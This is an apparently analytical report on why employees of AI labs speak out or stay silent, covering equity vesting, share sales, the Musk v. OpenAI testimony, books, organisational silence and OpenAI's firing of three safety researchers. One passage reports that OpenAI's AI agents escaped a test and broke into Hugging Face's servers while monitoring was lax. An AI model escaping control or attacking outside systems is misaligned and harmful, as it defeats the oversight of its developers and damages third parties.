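What Coxon gave up does not show that his colleagues agree with him. RMF24, citing the Journal, described him as one of the first Anthropic employees to leave over the risks of AI. Those who stayed may disagree with him, or they may have the same fears but care more about their equity. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, has publicly agreed with Coxon, which is better evidence of colleagues' opinions than anything Coxon gave up.

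It also matters why a person gave up equity. Coxon would have lost the same unvested shares if he had resigned silently, so the loss shows how much he wanted to leave, and less directly how much he wanted to speak. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement shows more clearly that he wanted to speak, because he had already resigned and believed he was giving up vested equity to keep his right to criticise the company.

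Coxon's loss may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. If his grant vested evenly over four years, waiting two more months would have given him one-eighth of it, which would be $500,000 on a $4 million grant. He would still have forfeited the other seven-eighths by leaving in November. He therefore demonstrably gave up only the first eighth by not waiting, although it might have become much more valuable with Anthropic's listing approaching.

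A short tenure makes leaving cheaper in another way. Under a one-year cliff, someone who resigns after four months has worked four months towards shares she will never receive, while someone who resigns after eleven months has worked almost three times as long without receiving any. Coxon also still had his OpenAI equity, and the publicity may have improved his prospects. He told Wired that he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditing or transparency organisation.

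Four months also limits what a person can see. Coxon's statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety fits a careful company, but it could also be true if there were problems in teams he never worked with or in decisions made before he arrived. His comparison of the two labs is uneven because he knew OpenAI for much longer. But a recent arrival may notice habits that long-serving staff no longer question.

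### When shares make speech easier

Equity can also make it easier for employees to speak publicly once they have sold it. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. A researcher who has sold several million dollars' worth of shares can pay a lawyer and live without a salary, and does not need another lab to hire her.

Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount to a person, which allows a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose two employees each face a 10% chance of losing $3 million in unvested shares. For an employee with $500,000 in other wealth, the risk is as bad as losing about $620,000 for certain. For one who has already cashed out $20 million, it is as bad as losing about $320,000, so the threat is about half as strong.

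Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. This fits the idea that wealth frees people to speak. But long-serving employees have also seen more and had longer to become disillusioned, so the pattern alone does not show that money made the difference.

Current employees who hold shares have a reason to speak well of the company. For most of them, the direct financial reward is tiny. If a cheerful post raised the share price by 0.001%, an employee with $4 million in shares would gain $40. Employees have more to gain from pleasing the managers who decide on promotions and new grants. It is also easier to believe that a company is doing good when one's own fortune depends on it. Some Anthropic staff have pledged part of their equity to charity, but this doesn't entirely solve the problem,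 because they may still want their charities to receive as much as possible.

Statements friendly to a lab can also be costly signals, but they rarely are. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He gave up little by making that promise. Delaying a profitable model for months to keep it would be much stronger evidence that he meant it.

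### Evidence that would separate the effects

Researchers could distinguish these effects if a lab gave them confidential records of what each employee owned, sold and publicly said. If unvested shares keep people silent, then among employees with similar wealth, those with more unvested equity should criticise the lab less, and the difference should largely disappear once they leave. If having money makes people freer to speak, employees should criticise the lab more after selling shares, even if they stay. And if shareholders praise the lab to protect their investment, they should praise it less often after they sell.

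Comparing employees who sold shares with those who didn't would be a misleading way to measure how selling affects public speech, because people who have lost faith in a company are more likely to sell. A tender offer open only to employees who have held their shares for a minimum period would allow a fairer test. Employees just above and just below that minimum should have similar opinions, but only those above it can sell.

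Anonymous statements offer another test of whether equity discourages criticism. Fear of losing unvested shares should reduce named criticism much more than anonymous criticism. If employees with large unvested holdings also offer little criticism in anonymous surveys, they may be more satisfied.

The effect of equity on public speech is hard to measure because so few employees speak publicly. If 1% do, and 300 employees fall on each side of a tender offer's eligibility limit, each group would have about three speakers. If six of those who could sell spoke and three of the others did, the difference could easily be due to chance.

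## The timing of accounts around share sales, lawsuits and books

Employees choose when to speak as well as whether to, though a court or publisher sometimes sets the date. An employee might see something in 2022, describe it to a biographer in 2024 and have the account published in 2025. Monthly counts of public accounts therefore measure when the accounts came out, which can be long after things went wrong.

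### Insider accounts from 2023 to 2026

The table lists 14 widely reported accounts alongside the share sales, stock market listings, lawsuits and books that might explain their dates. An account matches a share sale or listing if it appeared in the same calendar month or the next one and the shares were in the speaker's latest employer. It matches a lawsuit if the speaker gave it as part of the case. Companies don't publish individual vesting dates, so the table can't show whether vesting explains when people spoke, although Jacob Coxon is known to have left Anthropic two months before his first shares vested.

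| Date | Account | Matching event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to speak about AI risk | None |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike criticises OpenAI after resigning | None |
| June 2024 | Right to Warn open letter | None |
| October 2024 | Suchir Balaji criticises OpenAI's use of copyrighted material | None |
| 11 April 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees submit a court brief | Lawsuit |
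| 20 May 2025 | Karen Hao and Keach Hagey publish books on OpenAI and Altman | Books |
| July 2025 | Calvin French-Owen publishes a friendly essay on OpenAI | None |
| 1 October 2025 | Ilya Sutskever answers lawyers' questions under oath | Lawsuit |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI | None |
| April–May 2026 | Current and former OpenAI staff testify at a trial | Lawsuit |
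| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | None |
| September 2026 | Tomek Korbak and David Robinson criticise OpenAI | OpenAI share sale |
| 21 October 2026 | Sofia Liguori explains why she left Google DeepMind | None |
| 28 November 2026 | Former Anthropic employees talk to Fortune | Anthropic listing |

Eight of the 14 accounts don't coincide with a share sale, listing, lawsuit or book. The matches with lawsuits and books are unsurprising, since nobody can testify without a case. The other two matches are with share sales or listings, and both have other plausible explanations. Korbak posted three days after Coxon's resignation made news, and according to Mills, Coxon had pointed to a series of recent cyber incidents at the labs. OpenAI's staff knew about those incidents too. The Fortune article appeared in the month Anthropic went public, when any reporter had a reason to write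 about the company.

### Share sales and listings

OpenAI has let staff sell shares roughly once a year. According to Walter (2026) in *OpenAI-Aktie*, it held a $1.5 billion sale in November 2024 and much larger ones in October 2025 and around August 2026. In the latest sale, OpenAI bought the shares with its own money instead of bringing in investors.

The October 2025 sale involved more than 600 current and former employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had tripled the limit per person to $30 million, and about 75 people reached it. They received about $2.25 billion in total, while the others averaged roughly $8 million each. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, so nobody hired after October 2023 qualified.

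If critics wait to sell their shares before speaking, they should be quiet in the months before a sale and speak soon after it. The increase in criticism should come from people who were eligible to sell. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2024 and criticized it in November 2025 would not fit this pattern, because she had nothing to sell that autumn. Former employees should follow the same pattern as current ones, and a large sale should produce a larger increase than a small one.

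The timeline doesn't clearly show accounts clustering around share sales. It has no accounts in the two months around the 2024 sale, and only Sutskever's testimony, given for a lawsuit, in the two months around the 2025 sale. One possible reason is that a tender offer rarely ends a person's dependence on the company. Somebody who sold $30 million of shares in 2025 may have had more to sell in 2026, and OpenAI's documents had once given it the power to exclude people from sales. A sale can also make people speak before it happens. OpenAI had one pending in November 2023, when most of its staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

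A stock market listing gives former employees more independence, because they can sell through any broker once their lockup ends. Anthropic's listing is therefore a better test than a tender offer, and the sums are large enough for one. Its employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity on the first day (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of $44 million each, though a few people may hold much of it.

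Anthropic's staff become free to sell their shares in stages. On the first day of trading, directors, current and former employees and consultants could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, but the number sold is not yet public. More shares become available on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes the December release as one for small investors, so these dates may matter little to employees, whose next chance to sell comes after the annual results.

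After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most employees will have to use trading plans. An employee sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. Someone with a sale planned for May has a reason not to say anything in March that might lower the price. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the largest release, of up to 3 billion shares held by employees and other shareholders, comes no later than 180 days after the prospectus. That deadline is 17 May 2027. Because the payouts are spread over so many months, criticism from people who wait to be paid would rise slowly, which is harder to detect than a sudden increase.

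OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer for a listing. The company filed confidentially for one in June 2026, and on 4 November Brockman said it would probably be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut the valuation it was seeking from investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

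Criticism can surge around a share listing because of the publicity, even if no critic was waiting to sell. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic" accusing the company of abandoning its safety commitments. The signatories named in Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* are mostly academics and industry figures from outside Anthropic. The next day, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. He had forfeited his Anthropic shares, so he cannot have been waiting for a lockup to end.

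*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was published nine days after the listing. It drew on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Nolan did not report whether these sources owned shares. Her article also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler was already a public critic of OpenAI, so his comments added another public account that month but no new insider.

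### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued it, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The case produced voluntary statements first and sworn testimony later.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge to accept an amicus brief, an argument from people who are not parties to a case. They wrote that the non-profit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up control of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). Most had worked on safety or policy. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025) notes that at least four had criticised the company before, so the brief added at most eight new public critics.

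One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a declaration in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about the exit agreements. Markov had moved to Anthropic, which might gain from OpenAI's troubles. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

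Less than two weeks later, another group that included former employees published an open letter against the same restructuring, according to Fortune. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who had filed the brief, also signed the letter. A count of that month's accounts would include both the brief and the letter, although OpenAI's restructuring plan prompted both.

Volunteers wrote the brief and the letter, but lawyers can use a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, to question people who would never have posted anything. Sutskever is the best example, because his farewell post was friendly and a tally of such posts would have counted him as satisfied. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of out-of-court questioning on 1 October 2025, he confirmed to Musk's lawyer that he had put screenshots in a memo. He also said that he had been thinking about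 his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before he and other directors dismissed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

On 6 May 2026, the court heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she said Altman told different people opposite things. In a 2022 memo, she had complained that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing "chaos and churn". She also recalled Musk creating chaos among the executives, so she was not simply helping his side.

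A current employee also testified at the trial. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described a tense staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk announced that Tesla would compete with OpenAI for engineers, according to The American Bazaar (2026). His account was awkward for Musk. A worried employee could not easily have volunteered a damaging account of OpenAI while working there, but a witness under oath has to answer questions from either side.

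Lawyers still decide whom to call and what to ask. On the eighth day, Musk's side called Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve behind the brief. The jury then saw parts of a video deposition by Natasha McCauley, a former board member, and heard an expert on non-profits whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, as Piedmont Exedra reports. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports that Musk's team cited eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty. That count can't be used to estimate the share of OpenAI's staff who distrust Altman, because the lawyers were looking for people who would help their case.

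Testimony has one advantage over an interview because the other side can challenge it on the spot. But the outcome of this trial does not settle who was right. On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint.

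### Accounts in books

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* came out on the same day in May 2025. Hao, a journalist who had covered OpenAI for years, drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives. Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, based her biography of Altman on more than 250 interviews.

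Altman gave interviews to Hagey and wrote on X before publication that OpenAI had taken part in only two books, hers and one by Ashlee Vance. Hao worked without the company's cooperation and left many of her sources unnamed. A contented employee could presumably talk to Hagey without worrying, while anyone still at OpenAI who talked to Hao was taking a risk. This difference probably affected who agreed to talk, even when both writers approached the same people.

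Books depend less on volunteers than resignation letters do, because a biographer contacts people who would never have gone public alone. The ninety employees interviewed are also a far larger group than the twelve who signed the brief. But people can refuse an interview, and authors look for those who were present at dramatic moments, so the ninety are not a cross-section of the staff either.

A book also makes several years of material public at once. Hao's sources described events from OpenAI's founding in 2015 onwards, but a tally by publication date would put all of their accounts in May 2025. She reported, for example, that Sutskever had talked to colleagues in 2023 about building a bunker before OpenAI released AGI. The public learned of this about two years later, when the publisher released the book.

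The same event can appear in more than one account. Altman's dismissal in November 2023 features in both books and in the testimony at the 2026 trial, so a reader counting revelations could easily count it three times.

### Testing whether accounts follow an event

A researcher who suspects that people speak after share sales should list the sales and choose a window, such as one month either side, before looking at any accounts. She can then compare the number of accounts in each window with the number she would expect from departures alone. Departures matter because a sale may prompt many employees to leave, and people who leave are more likely to speak.

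Suppose a lab loses 50 people in an ordinary month and 4% of them speak publicly soon afterwards, which makes two accounts a month. Six accounts then appear in the month after a share sale. If accounts arrive independently at an average of two a month, six or more would appear in only 1.7% of months, so it looks as though people were waiting to get their money before speaking.

But suppose 100 people left that month instead of 50. At the same 4%, the researcher should expect four accounts, and six or more would appear 21% of the time. Money could still have mattered, since people may well have waited for the sale before resigning, but once they had left they were no more likely to speak publicly than other leavers.

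She should also look at the month before the sale, when people waiting for it would have kept quiet. Say 50 people left in that month and one of them spoke. Six of the seven accounts then came after the sale, but so did two-thirds of the departures. If leavers were equally likely to speak in both months, there would be a 26% chance of at least six of the seven accounts coming after the sale. She can make this comparison without knowing how often leavers normally speak.

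Searching many windows makes a false discovery more likely. If the researcher checks 12 separate events, each with two expected accounts, the chance that at least one is followed by six or more is about 18%, even if none of the events had any effect. A simple correction is to multiply the 1.7% chance for a single event by 12 and judge the evidence by the result, about 20%. She also has to count the windows she tried and dropped, including windows of different lengths around the same event.

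These calculations assume that accounts are independent, but often they are not. After Coxon resigned, colleagues endorsed his concerns and Dario Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Accounts that prompt one another will cluster even when no sale or trial is near. One remedy is to keep the dates of the accounts fixed, move the event dates to random months thousands of times, and count how often the random windows contain as many accounts as the real ones.

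The timeline is just long enough for a crude version of this test at OpenAI. Leaving out the lawsuit and the books, it has six entries about the company between May 2024 and November 2026. Each of the three share sales has a window of two calendar months, so the windows cover six of those 31 months. About one of the six entries would be expected to fall in a window by chance, and one did. If Korbak and Robinson are counted separately, two of seven did, which would also often happen by chance. The test could have detected only a very strong effect, since about four of the six entries would have had to fall in the windows to make chance an unlikely explanation.

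### Convenient dates and sudden bursts

Even a clear pattern would explain only why people spoke in a particular month. Suppose that 60% of honest accounts and 60% of dishonest ones appear just after a share sale, because having money makes speaking safer for everyone. The date then doesn't help distinguish them. Timing is a reason for suspicion only if dishonest accounts are more likely than honest ones to appear at that point, as might happen if dishonest people held a rival's shares and wanted to disrupt a listing. Timing matters even less when a document supports the account. Murati wrote her memo in 2022, before Musk sued, so the lawsuit cannot have influenced what she wrote, although the memo became public because of it.

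When many accounts come out at once, the problems they describe can also seem to have happened at once. Suppose a lab has one serious safety failure every month for two years, and a trial makes all 24 public in its final week. A chart of the failures by publication date would show a well-run company that suddenly collapsed, even though the lab had been equally careless throughout. At the real trial, Achiam described a 2018 meeting, Murati's memo dated from 2022, McCauley spoke about the board's doubts in 2023, and Campbell spoke about the closure of her team in 2024. The jury heard all of this within three weeks in spring 2026, and none of it was about OpenAI's behavior that spring.

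## Why most current employees say nothing in public

Most of the accounts in that timeline came from people who had left a lab or were about to leave. Roughly 15,000 people still work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and only a small minority of them have publicly criticised or defended their employer. The rest include both people with no complaint and people with a serious one, and outsiders cannot tell from their silence which are which.

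### Contented employees and silent critics

Satisfied employees have little reason to speak, and an ordinary week on the safety team makes a weak news story. An employee who wants to defend the company may need the press office's approval for an interview, and readers may dismiss what she says as promotion.

An employee who wants to criticize her lab may stay quiet because she fears losing her job and her unvested shares. She may also believe that her colleagues disagree with her and that speaking up would only make her unpopular. Or she may think she can achieve more by staying and arguing internally, which a public attack would make harder. Wiblin argues that internal objections often work because the companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave.

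Employees who keep quiet in public may have complained inside the company. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter's source for this account was The New York Times. Until the newspaper reported it, outsiders could not tell those two employees from colleagues who had noticed nothing.

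An employee's silence is therefore very weak evidence about her opinion. In the first example, a lab had 200 critics among 1,000 staff, and 10 critics and 2 others spoke publicly. Of the 988 who stayed silent, 190, or 19%, are critics. Critics make up 20% of the whole staff, so learning that an employee has kept quiet should hardly change an estimate of her views. A company that cites its thousands of silent employees as evidence of satisfaction makes as big a mistake as a reader who generalises from the twelve speakers.

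### Organisational silence and preference falsification

The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the idea of organisational silence in a 2000 article of that name. They argued that when employees withhold concerns, the cause is often the organisation rather than individual timidity. In their account, silence starts with managers who dislike criticism and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers centralise decisions, rarely ask for feedback and react badly when they get it. Employees talk to one another and conclude that raising problems is futile, dangerous or both. New recruits can pick up this belief from colleagues without ever having tried to complain.

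For a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries. About 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers.

Morrison and Milliken wrote about silence towards managers, which doesn't always coincide with silence towards the public. A lab may have few public critics because it listens to its staff and they have already got some of what they wanted, or because it ignores them and they have given up.

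The economist Timur Kuran described a related problem in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) called preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. An employee falsifies her preference if she privately opposes a product launch but applauds when her manager announces it. This misleads her colleagues more than silence would, because they count her as a supporter.

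Suppose a team of ten is about to launch a model, and seven of them privately think it needs more testing. Each of the seven would object if someone else did so first. The manager asks for objections and nobody speaks, although an anonymous vote would have gone seven to three against the launch. Each of the seven takes the others' silence as approval and leaves the meeting more convinced that she is alone in her doubts.

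Now suppose the seven differ in how many colleagues must object before they will. Ana will object on her own, Ben will object once one person has, Chloe once two have, and so on up to the seventh, who waits for six. Ana speaks, and the other six follow one by one. But if Ana has left the company, Ben waits for somebody else to start, and nobody objects. The number of open critics falls from seven to zero, even though six of the remaining nine people still oppose the launch.

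Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. At a lab, it means that a sudden wave of criticism doesn't show that opinion has suddenly changed, and that losing one or two outspoken people can silence many others.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, were among the OpenAI employees most willing to speak first. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the Pacing the Frontier petition made popular.

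The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of the investigation in late October, and Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reprints it. On 1 September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

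According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and had helped METR analyse the attack. The investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

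That day, OpenAI told the press that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they were The Information's source and said that the article had undermined their work. They believed they had stayed within the company's rules, some of which OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

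OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said debates about safety at OpenAI were often "spirited and highly critical". They also agreed with the letter about monitoring and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

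The table gives each researcher's account of what OpenAI told them when it dismissed them, along with the company's replies, as reported by Hindustan Times and in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way and through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings |
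| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed company secrets first | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked | It had no problem with the access itself |

Wiblin found these reasons weak and thought they were probably pretexts, partly because they differed between people OpenAI dismissed at the same time. But the three people could have broken different rules, and a company that suspects a leak may hold simultaneous meetings so that nobody can warn the others. OpenAI's answer about Wang is harder to interpret. If the access was not a problem, either she misunderstood the reason or the company objected to something she did with what she read. She says she opened one sensitive email by mistake,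 reported it within minutes and shared it with nobody.

### What remains unknown

By the end of October OpenAI had not publicly identified the information, the recipient or any resulting harm. Its statements of 1 and 9 October did not accuse the three of being The Information's source. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a "pattern of misconduct". Korbak says the company gave him nothing in writing, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

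All three had publicly expressed alarm shortly before OpenAI dismissed them, which looks suspicious. But some overlap between outspoken and dismissed staff would be likely even if the investigators had ignored what people posted. Staff who work closely with outside safety groups are more likely than their colleagues both to speak out and to break a rule about talking to outsiders.

How OpenAI treated the other employees the security team interviewed would be better evidence. It would support the researchers' claim of a pretext if quiet employees had sent outsiders similar disappearing messages and kept their jobs, and support the company if they too had been dismissed or disciplined. Neither side has published this information.

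On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI a letter asking for some of the missing facts. It contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. In mid-November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged that its internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That case could eventually force employees to testify, as Musk's did.

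A similar dispute arose earlier, in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claims that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board, which the blogger thezvi finds credible. Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him exactly which action it dismissed him for, and thezvi thinks that telling him made the company look worse. OpenAI may therefore have learned to say less, although employers also have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss dismissals in public.

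### Why the firings can silence people either way

A chilling effect occurs when people who were not punished stay silent because they saw others punished or because the rules are unclear. It depends on what employees believe might happen to them, so the firings could have this effect even if OpenAI's account of them is completely accurate.

Maya, from the earlier example, has $3 million of unvested shares. She speaks publicly because doing so is worth $500,000 to her, more than her expected loss of $304,000. Suppose her employer then dismisses three outspoken colleagues, who claim it punished them for speaking. She thinks the company's explanation is twice as likely to be true as theirs. If the company is telling the truth, her own risk is still 10%, but if her colleagues are right, it is 30%. Her overall risk is now about 17% and her expected loss about $504,000, so she stays silent even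 though she thinks the company is probably telling the truth.

Vague rules further discourage employees from speaking publicly. An employee who knew exactly what the three had done could avoid it and keep posting. As Korbak and colleagues wrote, if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The phone searches may also discourage anonymous sources, since staff now know that investigators may ask to see their private messages. By contrast, Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would get employee-like access, and told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model design.

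The evidence that the firings have discouraged employees from speaking is still weak. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute and those colleagues are anonymous. In October, thezvi noted that people at OpenAI had not commented, and quoted two former employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, who criticised the company. Current staff may be silent because they are afraid, because they don't know the facts, or because they think OpenAI was right. A better test would compare the change in how often OpenAI's staff criticised their employer after 1 October with the change at Anthropic over the same months.

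Dismissals can also provoke criticism. Miceli and colleagues found that threats lead some whistleblowers to go to outsiders, and the three researchers have attracted far more attention since losing their jobs than before. The number of public statements could therefore rise even as most remaining staff become more cautious.

OpenAI's promises are unlikely to reassure nervous employees. thezvi points out that the company would promise an open culture whether or not it meant to have one, so employees have to judge it by what it does. He suggests that an important early test would be whether OpenAI writes clear rules on working with outside safety organisations.

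On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. The restriction may protect trade secrets, but it means that a worried employee who is not on the list could not talk to Apollo's assessors in any depth without OpenAI finding out. Wang had already said she feared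 that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### Serving staff who criticised their employers

Some current employees speak publicly despite the fear that keeps others silent. The day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, posted that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one, as Stanciuc reported.

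This is an unusually frank statement from a senior employee about his own field. It supports Coxon's warning about the danger more clearly than it supports Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, because Hubinger also wrote that he believed the company was trying its best. A tally that recorded only whether he agreed with Coxon would not show that difference.

OpenAI employees challenged the company's president, Greg Brockman, over politics. He and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to candidates). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans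 donated in a personal capacity.

At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about Leading the Future, an unnamed employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June OpenAI published a post saying that it did not direct the group and that no outside political organisation spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal Slack messages.

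Two researchers commented on the post under their own names. Jason Wolfe said he was happy with OpenAI's statement and that he disliked "a lot of things I've heard" about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain welcomed having something to show congressional staff. Their comments were much milder than the unnamed employee's description of the meeting. This may be a coincidence, but employees who sign their names have good reason to combine complaints with praise, so even they may object more strongly than their statements suggest.

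Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports that Brockman told staff at the end of September that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had no plans to donate more. They had previously pledged another $25 million. His explanation suggests that the employees' objections mattered, though Casar, who had campaigned against the group, credited political pressure from progressives. Most of the argument took place in meetings and on Slack, and outsiders learned about it only because somebody passed on what was said.

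Political donations give some evidence of the political views of employees who never comment in public, because US campaign-finance records list many donors' employers. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, reported that OpenAI employees' donations aligned more with Anthropic's politics than with Brockman's. But donors are self-selected, as are employees who speak publicly, and US law bars foreign staff without permanent residence from donating. An employee can also reject Brockman's politics and still think OpenAI builds its models carefully.

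### Who can afford to criticise a lab

Hubinger, Wolfe, Jain, Korbak and Balesni are technical researchers. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini. None of the six worked in sales, finance, recruiting, operations or ordinary product engineering.

One likely reason is that employees such as recruiters and accountants mostly lack bargaining power. Curi reports that competition between the labs pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington.

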